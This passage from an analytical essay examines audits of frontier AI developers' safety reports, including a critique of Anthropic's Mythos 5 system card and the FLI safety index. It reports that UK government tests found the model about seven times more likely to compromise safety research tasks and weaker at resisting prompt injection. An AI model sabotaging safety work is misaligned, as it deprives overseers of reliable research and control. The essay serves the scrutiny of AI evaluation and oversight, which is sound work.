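Chaudhury describes the smaller study as a proof of concept. With 61 claims, sampling error alone gives an interval of roughly 13% to 33%. The finding that outsiders can check only a minority of the claims would probably hold if a second coder rated them. Mahule's finding that safety claims are the weakest is less secure, since a coder who worries about safety may hold those claims to a stricter standard. Someone else could check this with little effort by rating a random sample without seeing the first ratings.

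### A closer reading of one report

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarizes a more detailed study of one document, Anthropic's June 2026 report. Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared it with four earlier Anthropic reports and with others from OpenAI and Google, but did not test the models.

The researchers concluded that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some of the headline results depended on in-house testing software, private evaluation methods, very large computing budgets or settings unavailable to the public. The researchers found similar practices at the other companies. They thought Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI and Google about comparisons with competitors and about contamination (test questions that end up in the training data), although it had stopped publishing some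 details about contamination.

Simula's most serious criticism is that Anthropic reported declines in Mythos 5's safety quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. Tests by a UK government institute, which Anthropic included in its report, found the model about seven times more likely than older models to compromise safety research tasks. It had also become worse at resisting prompt injection and handling conversations about self-harm.

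An extraction form can record the headline and the declines without showing whether the headline was fair. Anthropic wrote in its launch announcement that misaligned behavior was "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8". That statement and the UK result can both be accurate, because the statement is based on a different test, Anthropic's own automated assessment. A reader would also need the underlying rates, since an increase from 0.1% to 0.7% is much less alarming than one from 5% to 35%. The criticism is weaker for self-harm, because Anthropic acknowledged "some regressions" on suicide and self-harm in the opening pages of its report, though it added that updated instructions for its own app had largely dealt with them.

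The researchers also objected to a safeguard that reduced the model's performance on some advanced tasks without telling users. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic soon changed this, and the model now either refuses the request or passes it to a less capable model, and notifies the user either way. Before the change, an outsider re-running a test on those tasks could have gotten a lower score without knowing why.

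### Grades that mix disclosure with judgment

The Future of Life Institute's index grades the companies themselves, which a report audit does not do. Seven volunteer experts assess nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, and the grades are converted to a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A). In July 2026, Anthropic scored highest with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*.

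One of the six domains, information sharing, is mostly about disclosure. Others, such as risk assessment and current harms, are about what the company does and how its models behave. But Axios reports that the experts work largely from public policies, research and company disclosures. A company that tests well but publishes little could therefore lose marks in those domains too, and end up with the same total as one that tests badly but describes its testing fully. Higgins and colleagues advised against this kind of combined score for clinical trials.

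The institute does publish separate results for each domain, which helps. Unlike an auditor, it also wants to put reputational pressure on companies, and a single grade is easy to report. The leading positions don't seem to depend on one strict expert. If all seven experts count equally, three would have to lower Anthropic by a full grade in every domain before OpenAI overtook it. But as eWeek points out, the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs.

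### Better scores without better tests

Once developers earn points for disclosure, they can improve their scores without improving their tests, and can even do so by disclosing less. Suppose a form has 20 items per test, and a developer reports four tests, disclosing 15 items for each of the first three and 5 for the last. Its score is 50 of 80, or 63%. If it leaves the last test out of its next report, the score rises to 45 of 60, or 75%. A developer could also replace a complicated test of an AI agent with a multiple-choice quiz, which has fewer settings to describe.

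An auditor can catch the first trick by publishing the number of tests beside the percentage and listing any tests that have disappeared since the last report. An auditor can also make the items harder to satisfy. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) raised its standard for several indicators so that only useful disclosures count. The mean score fell by 17 points to 41 out of 100. The index had also added new indicators and companies, so the fall does not show that the same companies had become more secretive. Frequent changes like these make gaming harder, but they also make progress harder to follow from year to year.

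Supporters of disclosure can reply that its purpose is to help other people find weak tests. Samadi (2026), in *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*, similarly says that these documents cannot verify that a model is safe, but they do let others inspect the developer's claims. Simula's researchers could criticize the sevenfold increase because Anthropic had published it. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* could also argue that strong scores on dangerous tasks did not support a conclusion of safety because the developers had disclosed those scores. A company that published nothing would have avoided both criticisms, which is a good reason to give credit for openness.

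The reply is convincing only if the form collects the information a critic needs. The temperature setting helps someone repeat a test but does little to help them judge whether it was worth running. A sample question, a human score for comparison and the result that would have changed the developer's conclusion are much more useful for that. An auditor could report those items separately from the rest. The auditor could also check whether the disclosure score is related to quality by giving experts a random selection of high-scoring and low-scoring tests, without the scores, and asking which were well designed.
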